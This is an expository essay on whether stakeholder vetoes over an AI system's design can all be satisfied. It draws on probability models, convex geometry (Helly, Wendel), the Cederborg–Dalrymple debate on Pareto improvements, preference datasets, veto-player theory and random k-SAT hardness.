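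Comparing stakeholders in pairs cannot settle whether any policy is acceptable to all of them. Their demands might look unrelated in every pairwise comparison and still all permit one hidden policy, such as an existing system that everyone has learned to live with. Another group with identical pairwise statistics might have no policy that all its members accept.

### Opposed demands

Two holders are enough for a deadlock if each rejects everything the other accepts. In the common-factor model, two holders with correlation r both approve a policy with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), and this formula also holds when r is negative. The probability falls from 25% at r = 0 to 17% at r = −0.5 and 7% at r = −0.9. At r = −1 it is zero, so adding policies cannot produce one that both accept. If there are a million independent policies, two holders still have many options unless they are completely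 opposed.

Larger groups can deadlock with much weaker opposition between members. Suppose three stakeholders divide a fixed benefit, and each approves a policy only if it gives them more than an equal share. Their gains and losses relative to an equal share sum to zero, so they can't all be positive. If these gains and losses are normally distributed with equal variance, each pair has correlation −1/2. Any two stakeholders both approve one policy in six, but no policy satisfies all three.

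With m stakeholders, the same division gives each pair a correlation of −1/(m − 1), or about −0.05 for twenty stakeholders. Each pair then jointly approves 24.2% of policies, compared with 25% for independent verdicts, so the opposition is barely detectable in any single pair. The safe set is nevertheless always empty, whereas a pairwise correlation of +0.1 leaves an expected 360 survivors out of a million policies.

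### The effective number of stakeholders

Twenty stakeholders with correlated vetoes can be compared to a smaller group of independent ones, but the size of that group depends on which property of the twenty it has to match.

One way to convert correlated veto holders into an equivalent number of independent ones is to match how much the share of approvals varies from policy to policy. By Palaisti's variance formula, twenty holders with a score correlation of 1/2 are equivalent to 2.7 independent holders. Matching the chance of unanimous approval instead gives log₂ 21, or about 4.4. With 1,000 holders, matching the variance still gives about three independent holders, while matching the chance of unanimous approval gives about ten.

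Neither number determines whether the safe set is empty, because both are the same whether the common factor is the quality of each policy or a shared mood. With a shared mood, twenty veto holders cause a deadlock as often as 20.5 independent holders would if there are a million policies, and as often as 11.4 would if there are about a thousand. For the twenty stakeholders who divide a fixed benefit, the variance gives an effective number of 55, but their chance of unanimous approval is zero, which no finite number of independent holders would produce.

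## What changes when policies vary continuously?

So far, every design choice has had a list of separate settings, but many choices vary continuously, such as how often a system waits for human sign-off. An AI system can also randomise between any two policies, which gives a continuous range of mixtures. Some of these mixtures may be acceptable even when vetoes rule out every option on a finite menu. Whether any policy satisfies every veto then depends on geometry, specifically on whether the regions that the veto holders accept share a point.

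### Policies as shares of time

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies an AI system that acts for several people in a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in some state and chooses an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy sets the probability of each action in each state. Each person assigns a reward to each action in each state and judges a policy by its expected return, which here means the long-run average of those rewards.

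Averaging two policies' action probabilities doesn't necessarily average their results. Suppose the power-grid controller faces either a normal hour or a fault hour. After a normal hour, a fault occurs with probability 10%. In a fault hour, the controller either isolates the fault, which makes the next hour normal, or waits, which leaves the fault in place. Its policy is the probability q of isolating the fault. In the long run, faults start as often as they end, so the share of fault hours is 0.1/(0.1 + q). This share is 9% for q = 1 and 50% for q = 0.1, which average to about 30%. But at q = 0.55, halfway between the two policies, it is only 15%.

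Alamdari and colleagues avoid this problem by describing a policy by its state-action occupancy, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state. The controller has three such shares: x for normal hours, y for fault hours in which it isolates the fault, and z for fault hours in which it waits. The shares are nonnegative and add up to one, and 0.1x = y because entries into the fault state balance exits. Any shares that meet these conditions belong to a policy, with q = y/(y + z). The midpoint between the two policies' shares corresponds to q = 0.24, which does give faults 30% of the time.

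Because all the conditions are linear, the possible occupancies form a polytope, a flat-faced solid that may have many dimensions. The polytope is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Expected return is the sum of each share multiplied by its reward, so it is linear on the polytope. A holder who demands at least a given expected return therefore accepts the points in a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The safe set is the part of the polytope inside every holder's half-space, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether it is empty.

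The number of dimensions, d, is usually the number of states times one less than the number of actions. In one experiment, Alamdari and colleagues modelled a system that monitors five warehouses, each of which is normal, risky or having an incident. The model has 243 states and six actions, so its policies form a polytope of 1,215 dimensions.

### When a mixture satisfies everyone

Suppose the controller can respond to an alarm by acting at once or by calling an operator. The grid company wants it to act at once for at least 40% of alarms, and the union wants it to call an operator for at least 40%. Always responding the same way fails one of them. Tossing a coin at each alarm satisfies both, as does any policy that acts at once between 40% and 60% of the time. If each party had asked for 60%, as in Choo and colleagues' example, no mixture would have worked.

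Convexity also prevents mild demands from causing a deadlock, however many there are. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy gives every stakeholder a return at least as high as they would get from 1/e (about 37%) of all policies, measured by volume. The polytope's centre of gravity is such a policy. Branko Grünbaum showed that any flat cut through the centre of gravity leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so a half-space demand that rules out this point must reject more than 1/e of the policies.

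Any number of veto holders could therefore each reject a quarter of the policies without emptying the safe set, as long as each holder demands a minimum expected return. In the original grid example, which had three yes/no choices, five vetoes that each rejected a quarter of the policies were enough to cause a deadlock.

### Demands about every outcome

A demand about an average can be met despite individual failures. The union in the alarm example accepts that the controller will act without an operator up to 60% of the time. If the union insists that this never happen, randomising doesn't help. A randomised policy meets an absolute ban only if it never takes a forbidden action, and then a policy that always picks the same permitted action in each state meets the ban too. So if every policy without randomisation breaks some ban, every randomised policy does too.

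Choosing among policies at random can only spread the violations across the vetoes. In the original grid example, each of the eight policies breaks at least one of the five vetoes. The designers could choose at random among five policies that each break a different veto, so that each holder's condition fails 20% of the time. They can't get all five failure rates below 20%, because the rates must add up to at least 100%. This would resolve the deadlock only if the holders accepted some rate of failure, but they require that their conditions never fail.

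Some demands allow two policies but rule out mixtures of them. Suppose an action succeeds with probability u, and a stakeholder wants a predictable result, with a variance of at most 0.09. The variance is u(1 − u), so the stakeholder accepts u only if it is at most 10% or at least 90%. This acceptable set is not convex, so the theorems below don't apply to it.

### Tracing a deadlock to a small group

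Helly's theorem, which Eduard Helly discovered in 1913, limits how many parties it takes to cause a deadlock. If a finite number of convex sets in d dimensions have no point in common, then some group of at most d + 1 of them has no common point.

When a policy varies along one dimension, such as the share of alarms that go to an operator, each veto holder accepts an interval of values. If no value satisfies everyone, either one holder's demands can't be met or two holders' demands are incompatible. Checking whether each pair of holders' demands is compatible is therefore a reliable way to detect deadlock here, whereas pairwise comparisons can miss a deadlock among correlated yes/no verdicts.

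By the theorem, four convex sets in the plane have a common point if every three of them do. To see why, let x₁ be a point that lies in every set except perhaps set 1, and define x₂, x₃ and x₄ in the same way. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, its diagonals cross. Suppose one diagonal joins x₁ to x₃ and the other joins x₂ to x₄. Both x₁ and x₃ lie in sets 2 and 4, so the crossing point does too, by convexity. Both x₂ and x₄ lie in sets 1 and 3, so the crossing point lies in all four sets. Otherwise, one of the points, say x₄, lies in the triangle formed by the others. Those three all lie in set 4, so x₄ does too, and it already lies in the other three sets. Similar arguments cover more sets and higher dimensions.

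Checking groups smaller than d + 1 is sometimes not enough. If the controller has three possible responses to an alarm, its policies form a triangle, which has two dimensions. Suppose three stakeholders each want a different response at least 40% of the time. Any two can be satisfied together, since they need 80% in total, but all three cannot, since they need 120%.

In the warehouse experiment, the theorem would only limit the group to at most 1,216 holders, which doesn't help with a dispute among ten. But the relevant dimension can be much smaller than the polytope's. If every demand depends only on average cost, average outage time and average operator workload, each policy reduces to a point in three dimensions. Then, if a thousand holders are deadlocked, some group of at most four of them must be deadlocked too.

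Yes/no choices allow much larger irreducible deadlocks. With n choices, an irreducible deadlock can contain up to 2ⁿ demands, each rejecting a different policy. For 20 choices the maximum is more than a million, compared with 21 in 20 continuous dimensions.

### Improving on the current system

Suppose each of m holders demands a higher expected return than the current policy gives. The boundaries of their half-spaces then all pass through the current policy. If that policy lies in the interior of the polytope, the designers can move a short way in any direction, so some policy satisfies every holder exactly when some direction raises every holder's return. If the holders demanded only that their returns not fall, the current policy would always satisfy them.

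As a modelling assumption, let the holders' preferred directions be random and independent, with any direction as likely as its opposite. In the early 1960s, James Wendel found the exact probability that some change benefits all m holders:

2⁻⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ × [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, d − 1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Hug and Schneider (2021), in *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones*, express this as the chance that m − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads. A shared improvement is therefore certain for m up to d, and has probability exactly 1/2 at m = 2d. With ten dimensions, the formula gives:

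| Demands | Chance that a given change benefits everyone | Chance that some change does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.0 million | 0.50 |
| 25 | 1 in 34 million | 0.15 |
| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 0.031 |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 0.0005 |

The formula comes from counting regions. The m boundaries cut the space of directions into regions, and each holder either gains throughout a region or loses throughout it. In two dimensions, for example, m lines through a point create 2m regions. Reversing a holder's preference swaps gains and losses but leaves the boundaries in place, so any given region benefits everyone with probability 2⁻ᵐ. At most one region can benefit everyone, so the probability that one does equals the expected number of such regions, which is the total number of regions divided by 2ᵐ. In random k-SAT, by contrast, the expected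 number of solutions can be large even when it is unlikely that any solution exists.

With twenty demands in ten dimensions, the chance of deadlock is 50%, but any ten of the demands are certain to be compatible. A mediator who tested only groups of ten would therefore miss a deadlock. By Helly's theorem, if the twenty demands can't all be met together, some group of eleven can't be either, so testing every group of eleven would find the conflict.

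Hug and Schneider's results also show how quickly the chance falls. For large d, it drops from about 90% to 10% as m rises from 2d − 1.8√d to 2d + 1.8√d. With 1,000 dimensions, that drop happens between 1,943 and 2,057 demands.

Wendel's formula can also measure the value of randomising. Suppose a system faces 20 kinds of yes/no choice equally often and can answer "yes" to each with any probability. Its policies form a 20-dimensional cube, whose 2²⁰ corners are the policies that never randomise. Suppose the current system tosses a fair coin for every choice, which puts it at the centre of the cube, and 30 veto holders each demand something better. A given corner satisfies all 30 with probability 2⁻³⁰, so the chance that at least one corner does is at most 1 in 1,024 by the first-moment bound. The chance that some randomised policy satisfies all 30 is 97% by Wendel's formula.

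### Demands that lean the same way

If the holders' preferences are independent draws from one continuous distribution, a shared improvement is less likely under Wendel's assumption, that opposite directions are equally likely, than under any other such distribution. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) cites a proof of this by Uli Wagner and Emo Welzl.

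The size of the benefit depends on how many holders gain from the most popular change. Let α be the probability that a randomly drawn holder does not gain from it. Hayakawa and colleagues prove that once there are 3d/α demands, the chance of a deadlock exceeds 1 − 2⁻ᵈ. If the most popular change leaves 10% of holders no better off, then in ten dimensions a deadlock becomes more likely than not somewhere between 20 and 300 demands, and at 300 its probability is above 99.9%. As long as α stays fixed, the limit is at most a constant multiple of d. The limit disappears only if some change benefits everyone, so that α = 0.

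The range is narrower when preferences average to zero and follow a log-concave distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution. A result in *Hypercontractivity Meets Random Convex Hulls* (2022) implies that the probability of deadlock is then at least one-half by about 3ed demands in d dimensions, or 8.2 per dimension. The lower limit is still two per dimension.

### How many dimensions a demand uses up

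A holder with several conditions accepts fewer than half of all directions. The acceptable directions form a convex cone, which contains every positive multiple and every mixture of its points. *Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) measures the size of a cone by its statistical dimension. A random vector with d independent standard normal coordinates has a nearest point in the cone, and the statistical dimension is that point's squared distance from the tip, averaged over many draws.

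For a flat subspace, the statistical dimension is the ordinary dimension. For a half-space, the d − 1 coordinates along the boundary contribute one each on average. The last coordinate counts only when it points into the half-space, which happens half the time, so it contributes 1/2 on average. The demand therefore reduces the statistical dimension by 1/2, from d to d − 1/2.

Amelunxen and colleagues proved that two randomly oriented cones almost certainly share a direction if together they use up fewer than d dimensions, and almost certainly don't if they use up more. The transition is about √d dimensions wide. *The achievable performance of convex demixing* (McCoy and Tropp, 2013) extended this rule to any number of cones. Each half-space uses up half a dimension, so m half-spaces reach the limit at m = 2d, which agrees with Wendel's result.

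An exact version of the rule gives Wendel's full formula too. For half-spaces, Amelunxen and colleagues' formula for several cones becomes

2⁻⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ × [C(m, d − 1) + C(m, d − 3) + C(m, d − 5) + …].

Replacing each C(m, j) with C(m − 1, j) + C(m − 1, j − 1) turns this into Wendel's sum.

The same calculation gives a lower limit when the current system never randomises. Such a system sits at a corner of the cube of yes/no choices, where each probability can move in only one direction. The available changes therefore form a cone with statistical dimension d/2, half that of the full space, even before any stakeholder makes a demand. This lowers the limit from 2d demands to d.

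Random k-SAT has a similar limit, predicted to be 4.267 clauses per yes/no choice when each clause involves three choices. In both models, the number of demands the designers can meet is proportional to the number of independent choices. The two constants are not directly comparable, because a three-choice clause rejects an eighth of all policies, while each half-space here rejects half of all directions.

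This proportionality depends on each demand using up a fixed number of dimensions. A holder might instead accept only changes within a certain angle of a preferred direction. Amelunxen and colleagues show that such a cone has a statistical dimension of about d sin²(angle) in d dimensions, so it uses up a fixed share of them, cos²(angle). At 60 degrees this share is a quarter, so four such holders reach the limit. At 80 degrees, where the cone is close to a half-space (90 degrees), the limit is about 33 holders, whether the policy has a thousand dimensions or a million.

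## Do real stakeholders behave like random constraints?

In most of the models so far, a deadlock takes many demands, because no single demand rules out very much. But among billions of people, some hold absolute views that contradict each other. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals developers should give a powerful AI, argues that if everyone has a veto, two such people are enough to rule out every possible AI.

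### An AI that must leave nobody worse off

Cederborg was criticising a proposal by David Dalrymple, the former director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (Dalrymple, 2023) describes thirteen problems and how Safeguarded AI might solve each. The survey *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* bases its list of "orthodox" problems on Dalrymple's. The thirteenth is an ethical obligation to propose uses of powerful AI that are as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

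Dalrymple's approach was to accept different models and specifications from all stakeholders and search for a Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If they didn't agree, a random dictator policy would apply, under which one person chosen by lot decides.

Cederborg first objected to the fallback. Suppose a few fanatics want the AI to hurt everyone they consider a heretic as much as possible. Because one of the fanatics might become dictator, everyone else has a reason to concede a lot in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had proposed a similar procedure for combining all humanity's wishes, accepted this point. If 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, a 1% risk of hell outweighs nearly everything the others could gain. The 1% could therefore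 demand the entire future in return for doing no harm.

Dalrymple replied that the dictator would choose only among Pareto improvements, compared with a world without superintelligence. Torture would leave the heretics worse off, so no dictator could choose it. This answered the first objection but led Cederborg to a second. Some people believe that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and would prefer no such AI to one that neglects this duty. Since punishing heretics makes them worse off and sparing them makes these believers worse off, no AI can be an improvement for everyone.

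In a more extreme version, two fanatics define heresy differently, so that everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. If each objects to anything that benefits a heretic, no improvement in anybody's life is acceptable to both.

### Trade, reflection and other ways out

One commenter replied that trade could satisfy even a fanatic. Suppose nine heretics and one fanatic have a cake each, and an AI can make twenty more. The fanatic dislikes a heretic getting a cake as much as they like getting one themselves. If the fanatic gets eleven of the new cakes and each heretic gets one, the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2, and everyone is better off without any torture.

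This works with one fanatic but can fail with several. Suppose f people each resent a cake given to anyone else w times as much as they enjoy one of their own. If these people receive A cakes in total and everyone else receives H, their gains add up to

A − w[(f − 1)A + fH].

If none of them loses, this sum can't be negative. But once w reaches 1/(f − 1), it can't be positive either, and giving any cake to the rest of the population makes it negative. So with two fanatics like the one in the example, where w = 1, no way of sharing out the cakes benefits anyone without harming someone. With 101 such people, w = 1% is enough, so mild ill will can destroy the gains from trade if enough people share it.

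Cederborg answered that some people will not trade at all. In his example, Bob prefers a world without AI to one whose fate is decided by an unethical AI, no matter what he would get in return. Bob also thinks that any powerful AI that fails to punish heretics is unethical. Dave is a heretic who refuses to be punished, and both demands are hard requirements.

The commenter put the chance that people like Bob leave no Pareto improvements at 20%, and gave three reasons for doubt, warning that the numbers were neither stable nor precise:

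- Bob's views might not survive "extrapolation", which means working out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected for longer (20%).
- Some designs might escape the dilemma. An AI that was unable to punish Dave might have no duty to do so, or many AIs of human-level ability might each improve the world without deciding its fate (50%).
- An assembly of idealised delegates who knew everything might find a solution that nobody has thought of (80%).

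If these three failed independently, the chance that all of them fail would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8%. The commenter's higher figure makes sense if they tend to fail together.

Cederborg answered each of these. Reflection would have to change everyone with views like Bob's, not just one person. Even if Bob learned that an objectively correct morality disagreed with him, he might still not want an AI that followed it to decide the world's fate. To Bob, building an AI that can't punish Dave is another way of failing to punish him, and releasing many weaker AIs still decides the world's fate. No clever plan can satisfy both people if one demands exactly what the other refuses. The proposal also determines the set of Pareto improvements before the delegates start to negotiate, so nobody is responsible for making sure it isn't empty.

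The commenter then accepted that the argument held for Dalrymple's baseline, a world without superintelligence, and suggested a different one, in which the AI exists but does nothing. Bob could then no longer object to the AI's existence, since the baseline would include it. Cederborg replied that someone else might share Bob's morality but not regard an AI that never acts as being in charge of anything. That person would accept the baseline but object to any action the AI took.

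The commenter found this less convincing and proposed ignoring any preference for other people to suffer. Such preferences may not be rare, since more than 16% of people in a survey the commenter cited agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them.

Cederborg's next example involves no ill will. Builders in ancient Egypt used the stones of a ruined temple for a newer one, which later fell into ruin too. One person believes that a powerful AI must use the stones to rebuild the first temple, and another believes it must rebuild the second. Almost everyone else would accept either, but each of these two would reject any AI that rebuilt the other's temple. Excluding hostile preferences therefore doesn't guarantee an acceptable policy. Cederborg suggests giving people influence over whether an AI adopts preferences that concern them. That could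 protect Dave from Bob, but it would not settle the temple dispute, which concerns neither party personally.

Cederborg's conclusion follows if at least one person still makes an absolute demand after reflection, at least one other person can't accept it, and the rules enforce both vetoes. Among billions of people, the first two conditions are hard to dismiss. The third is a design choice, and in his list Dalrymple asks only for plans "as close as possible" to Pareto improvements. He also envisages AI that carries out bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water, and shuts down after a set time. The argument is much more convincing for an AI with unlimited scope than for a narrow one, because Bob objects to an AI that decides the fate of the world and might have no complaint about a power-grid controller.

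### How rare can a fatal demand be?

In random k-SAT, adding design choices makes room for more demands, but it doesn't help with Bob and Dave, who together rule out every policy. The closest equivalent in the random model is two flat demands for opposite values of the same choice. The chance of such a deadlock depends on how many people have a veto, not on how many policies there are.

Suppose two incompatible absolute demands each occur with frequency q in a population of M people, independently from person to person. The chance that nobody makes a given demand is (1 − q)ᴹ, or about e^(−qM). The chance that both demands are present is therefore about

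(1 − e^(−qM))².

The product qM is the expected number of people who make each demand. The chance of a deadlock is 0.9% when qM is 0.1, 40% when it is 1, and 99% when it is 5. If one person in a million makes each demand, a committee of a thousand is almost certain to avoid this deadlock, but a country of five million has a 99% chance of it.

When one demand is much rarer than the other, the rarer one determines the outcome. Almost everyone refuses to be tortured, so Bob's deadlock needs only one person who insists on punishment. The probability of at least one such person is 1 − e^(−qM), or 63% when qM is 1. Under universal vetoes, the outcome depends on the rarest demand that the rules honour, and the average stakeholder's views do little to predict it.

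Deadlock is more likely because many different conflicts are possible. If there are 100 unrelated pairs of incompatible demands, each with qM = 0.1, any particular pair causes a deadlock less than 1% of the time, but the chance that at least one pair does is 60%. Designers who examined each conflict separately could dismiss every one as unlikely and miss the overall risk.

Consulting a sample of the public can't rule out rare objections. If none of 100 randomly chosen people objects to a policy, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the share of the population who would object is still almost 3%. In a population of a million, that would be nearly 30,000 vetoes.

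### What people accept in practice

Cederborg's argument concerns the most extreme demands in a population. Dong and colleagues provide evidence about more typical demands, from five datasets that record how much each voter likes each option and which options the voter finds acceptable. Some voters are real people, some are national averages and some are simulated. The table shows how often at least one option was acceptable to every voter.

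| Dataset | Who judges what | Cases | Cases with a unanimously accepted option |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | annotators judge four AI responses to an ethical prompt | 319 | 175 |
| Moral Machine | 137 countries judge 100 policies for autonomous vehicles | 60 | 60 |
| Kidney allocation | 301 people judge 100 simulated recipients | 60 | 0 |
| Elections | survey respondents judge political candidates | 9 | 0 |
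| Synthetic | 50 simulated voters judge five options | 600 | 0 |

CoVal, released in 2026, is the most direct evidence about AI. In 55% of cases, at least one of the four responses passed every annotator's veto. Dong and colleagues left out prompts for which nobody objected to any response, which lowers this figure. Flagging unacceptable responses was optional and silence counted as approval, which may raise it. In the 175 cases where a response passed every veto, vetoes would still have ruled out 310 others that at least half of the annotators accepted.

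The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people whom an autonomous vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident. Dong and colleagues treated each country as one voter and estimated 24 weights from its residents' choices. They generated 100 random policies for each case. In half the cases, each country accepted only its favourite 20, 30 or 40 policies. If each country had chosen 40 policies at random, the chance that at least one policy would satisfy all 137 countries would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵³. Yet every case had at least one such policy. The countries' verdicts are therefore far from independent, and their dependence makes agreement more likely.

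However, a country's weights summarise the choices of everyone who took part there. One person with Bob's views would barely change them and would have no separate veto. Unanimity among 137 national averages is therefore weak evidence of unanimity among the participants.

In the kidney data, each respondent said how much weight eight features of a patient should have. Dong and colleagues then simulated recipients with random features. A respondent accepts any recipient whose weighted score is positive, which on average means half of all recipients. If the 301 verdicts on each recipient were independent, the most popular of 100 recipients would typically have about 57% approval. But one voting rule they tested, which favours options that win head-to-head comparisons, typically chose recipients with about 96% approval.

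In the common-factor model, a correlation of only about 0.33 between respondents' scores would give the best of 100 options that much support. None of the 60 cases had a recipient whom everyone accepted. At 96% approval, about 12 of the 301 respondents still object, and under universal vetoes a single objection rules out an option. A group can therefore agree far more than the independent model predicts and still have an empty safe set.

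Agreement was much weaker in the elections, where the same voting rule typically chose candidates with about 59% approval. Many of these respondents had opposing political goals. Disapproval is also weaker than a veto, because someone who disapproves of a candidate may still accept the result.

In the synthetic cases, unanimity depends heavily on the strictest voter. In four of the six versions, each simulated voter accepts a random number of options from zero to five, and so rejects everything with probability 1/6. The chance that all 50 voters accept at least one option is about 1 in 9,000. Unanimity is therefore almost impossible even in the version where the voters' rankings are very similar.

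### More veto players, or veto players further apart?

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a general theory of vetoes in government. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change, such as a party in a governing coalition. Each player accepts only changes that it prefers to the status quo. As with the safe set, adding a player never enlarges the range of acceptable changes. Whether it shrinks the range depends on how far the new player's preferences are from the other players' preferences.

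Suppose the power-grid controller sends 90% of alarms to an operator. Three parties would prefer 30%, 50% and 70%, and each accepts any share closer to its ideal than 90% is. The first accepts anything below 90%, the second anything between 10% and 90%, and the third anything between 50% and 90%. All three therefore accept any share between 50% and 90%, and the third party alone determines that range.

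A fourth party that wants 60% would not change the range, because it accepts everything between 30% and 90%. One that wants 85% would narrow the range to 80–90%. One that wants 95% would leave no acceptable change, because it wants more alarms to go to an operator while the others want fewer.

Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, a new veto player has no effect if its ideal policy lies in the convex hull of the existing players' ideals, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. If players judge policies by their distance from an ideal, a player prefers a new policy to the status quo when its ideal is on the new policy's side of the boundary halfway between the two policies. When all the existing ideals are on that side, so is every point in their convex hull, including the new player's ideal. The new player therefore accepts any change that the others all accept.

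In 1999 Tsebelis tested the theory on laws about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments with more veto players that were further apart ideologically produced fewer significant laws, as the theory predicts. Governments that stayed in office longer or differed more from the previous government produced more. Each government had only a handful of parties, so the test is better evidence about a few institutions with vetoes than about a veto for every citizen.

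Absorption is a serious problem for the independent model, in which the twentieth veto rules out, on average, as large a share of the remaining policies as the first. If the players' ideal policies are random draws along a single dimension, the twentieth lies outside the range of the first nineteen only 10% of the time. On average, only about six of the twenty extend the range, counting the first two. Counting vetoes can therefore greatly overstate how much they restrict policy.

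This advantage disappears when stakeholders disagree about many unrelated issues. The convex hull of twenty points has at most nineteen dimensions. If stakeholders disagree along at least twenty independent dimensions and their ideals are random draws from a continuous distribution, the next player's ideal almost surely lies outside this hull, so the absorption rule never applies. The rule helps most when a few broad disagreements, such as safety against cost, account for most of the stakeholders' demands.

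Whether the random model is too pessimistic or too optimistic depends largely on how many people have vetoes. In one kidney case, a recipient has 96% approval among 301 respondents. If ten of those respondents held vetoes, the chance that all ten would accept that recipient is about 66%. If each person instead accepted each recipient independently with probability 0.5, the chance that at least one of the 100 recipients would be acceptable to all ten is only 9%. The independent model therefore greatly exaggerates the risk of deadlock for a small panel. With fifty respondents holding vetoes, the chance that all of them would accept the recipient with 96% approval falls to about 11%. If 4% of a large public objected to every policy on the menu, even the most popular one, giving everyone a veto would almost certainly leave no policy. A model that gives every stakeholder only narrow demands, as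 random k-SAT does, would miss that deadlock.

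## Can anyone find the compliant policy, or show that none exists?

Two vetoes that contradict each other are easy to spot. When the outcome depends on the combination of thousands of narrow demands, someone has to find a policy that satisfies them all or prove that none exists. In random k-SAT, either task can be infeasible even when we can be almost certain from the clause density whether a solution exists.

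### How the solutions break into clusters

Suppose the grid system's stakeholders required only that logging and human sign-off go together. Every acceptable policy would then have both or neither. Anyone changing one choice at a time would have to pass through a policy that some stakeholder rejects to get from one kind to the other.

Physicists expect something similar on a large scale in random k-SAT, as Bresler and Huang (2021) describe in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials*. At low densities, nearly all solutions belong to one large cluster. At the clustering threshold, this cluster shatters into exponentially many smaller ones, each with an exponentially small share of the solutions. Adding clauses shrinks the clusters until, at the condensation threshold, a few clusters of very unequal size hold most of the remaining solutions. Two solutions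 picked at random almost surely lie in different clusters before condensation, but have a real chance of sharing one afterwards. If three clusters held 50%, 30% and 20% of the solutions, that chance would be 38%.

Mathematicians have confirmed much of this picture. Gamarnik (2025), in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*, cites a proof that for every k ≥ 8, there are densities at which almost all solutions belong to groups that differ from one another on a fixed share of the variables. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Variable Connectivity in Random k-SAT*, located the change precisely for large k. They write the density as

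(2ᵏ/k)(ln k + ln ln k + c).

When c is below about 0.871, almost all solutions are connected by steps that change one choice at a time and never break a clause, and a fast algorithm can find a route between two typical solutions. From about c = 0.96, the solutions form separate groups, and every route between groups passes through policies that violate a number of clauses proportional to n. The exact value between these two at which the groups form is unknown.

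If stakeholders' demands behaved this way, an AI system could not move gradually from one family of acceptable policies to another without violating a fixed share of all the vetoes at some point.

### Why fast algorithms stop early

Sometimes a policy satisfies a clause through only one of the clause's k choices, so changing that choice would violate the clause. Wang and colleagues say such a clause forces the choice. To change a forced choice, a search must also change another choice in each clause that forces it, and other clauses may force those choices too.

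A satisfied clause can take any of 2ᵏ − 1 combinations of values, and k of these differ from the forbidden one on a single choice. In a typical solution, the average number of clauses that force a given choice is therefore about

(m/n) · k/(2ᵏ − 1).

At a density of 2ᵏ ln k/k, this average is about ln k, so a choice is free, meaning no clause forces it, with probability about 1/k. Each clause contains about one free choice on average. At higher densities most clauses contain none, and changing one choice tends to set off a long chain of repairs.

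The best proven guarantee for a fast algorithm also ends at roughly this point. When k is large, Amin Coja-Oghlan's algorithm Fix finds a solution in polynomial time up to about 2ᵏ ln k/k clauses per variable, while solutions exist up to about 2ᵏ ln 2. For k = 10, these formulas give about 236 and 709. An AI system with 1,000 design choices and 500,000 random ten-choice clauses would therefore almost surely have an acceptable policy, but no known fast algorithm is guaranteed to find it. The share of choices that are free in a typical solution falls from about 10% at 236 clauses per choice to about 0.1% at 709.

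The ratio between the two densities is k ln 2/ln k, which is 3 for k = 10 and 15 for k = 100. The figure of 236 is rough because the guarantee for Fix includes a correction factor that approaches one as k grows but may matter a lot at k = 10. Wang and colleagues' more detailed formula, which has the same leading term, gives a limit of about 410 for the connected phase. The gap is much smaller for three-choice clauses, where search algorithms provably succeed up to 3.52 clauses per choice and the predicted threshold is 4.267.

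### What is proved about the gap

Nobody has proved that every fast algorithm must fail in this gap. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* lists the question as open for polynomial-time algorithms in general. The proofs so far rule out particular methods, and Bresler and Huang collect the main results for large k:

| Method | How it searches | Provably fails from about |
|---|---|---|
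| DPLL | fixes choices one at a time and backtracks after a contradiction | a constant times 2ᵏ/k |
| Survey propagation guided decimation | fixes choices one at a time, using estimates from the cavity method | 2ᵏ ln k/k |
| Low-degree polynomials | calculates each choice from a polynomial of limited degree | 4.911 · 2ᵏ ln k/k |
| Walksat | changes a random choice in a violated clause | a constant times 2ᵏ(ln k)²/k |

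Backtracking, still the basis of many modern solvers, takes exponential time at densities where Fix is fast, so the failure of a popular method doesn't show that the problem itself is hard.

The result that Bresler and Huang proved themselves, on low-degree polynomials, applies to the widest class of algorithms, which includes Fix. But for k = 10 the formula gives 1,158 clauses per choice, which is above the satisfiability threshold, so the result rules out nothing there. The formula falls below 2ᵏ ln 2, which is roughly the threshold, only when k is at least 22.

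Their proof builds on the overlap gap property, which in its simplest form means that no two solutions lie at a medium distance from each other. Suppose an algorithm is stable, so that a small change to the formula changes its output only slightly. Starting from one random formula, we can replace the clauses one by one until the formula is unrelated to the first. The algorithm's first and last outputs are far apart and its output moves in small steps, so some output along the way must lie at a medium distance from the first. If no solutions exist at that distance anywhere along the sequence, the algorithm must have failed. For pairs of solutions, this gap appears only at about half the satisfiability threshold, so Bresler and Huang ruled out patterns of several solutions instead.

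Some problems have an overlap gap but are still easy to solve. The 2025 paper *Sharp Online Hardness for Large Balanced Independent Sets* gives the example of random XOR-SAT, in which each requirement fixes whether an even or odd number of its choices are "yes". These requirements are linear equations, which Gaussian elimination solves quickly. Real demands also have structure, which may help in the same way. Caragiannis and colleagues note that modern solvers often handle industrial formulas with thousands or even millions of variables.

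### Proving that the vetoes conflict

Anyone can verify an acceptable policy by checking it against the m requirements, but proving a deadlock takes an argument that covers all 2ⁿ policies. This is usually a resolution proof, which repeatedly combines two clauses containing opposite settings of one choice into a new clause without that choice.

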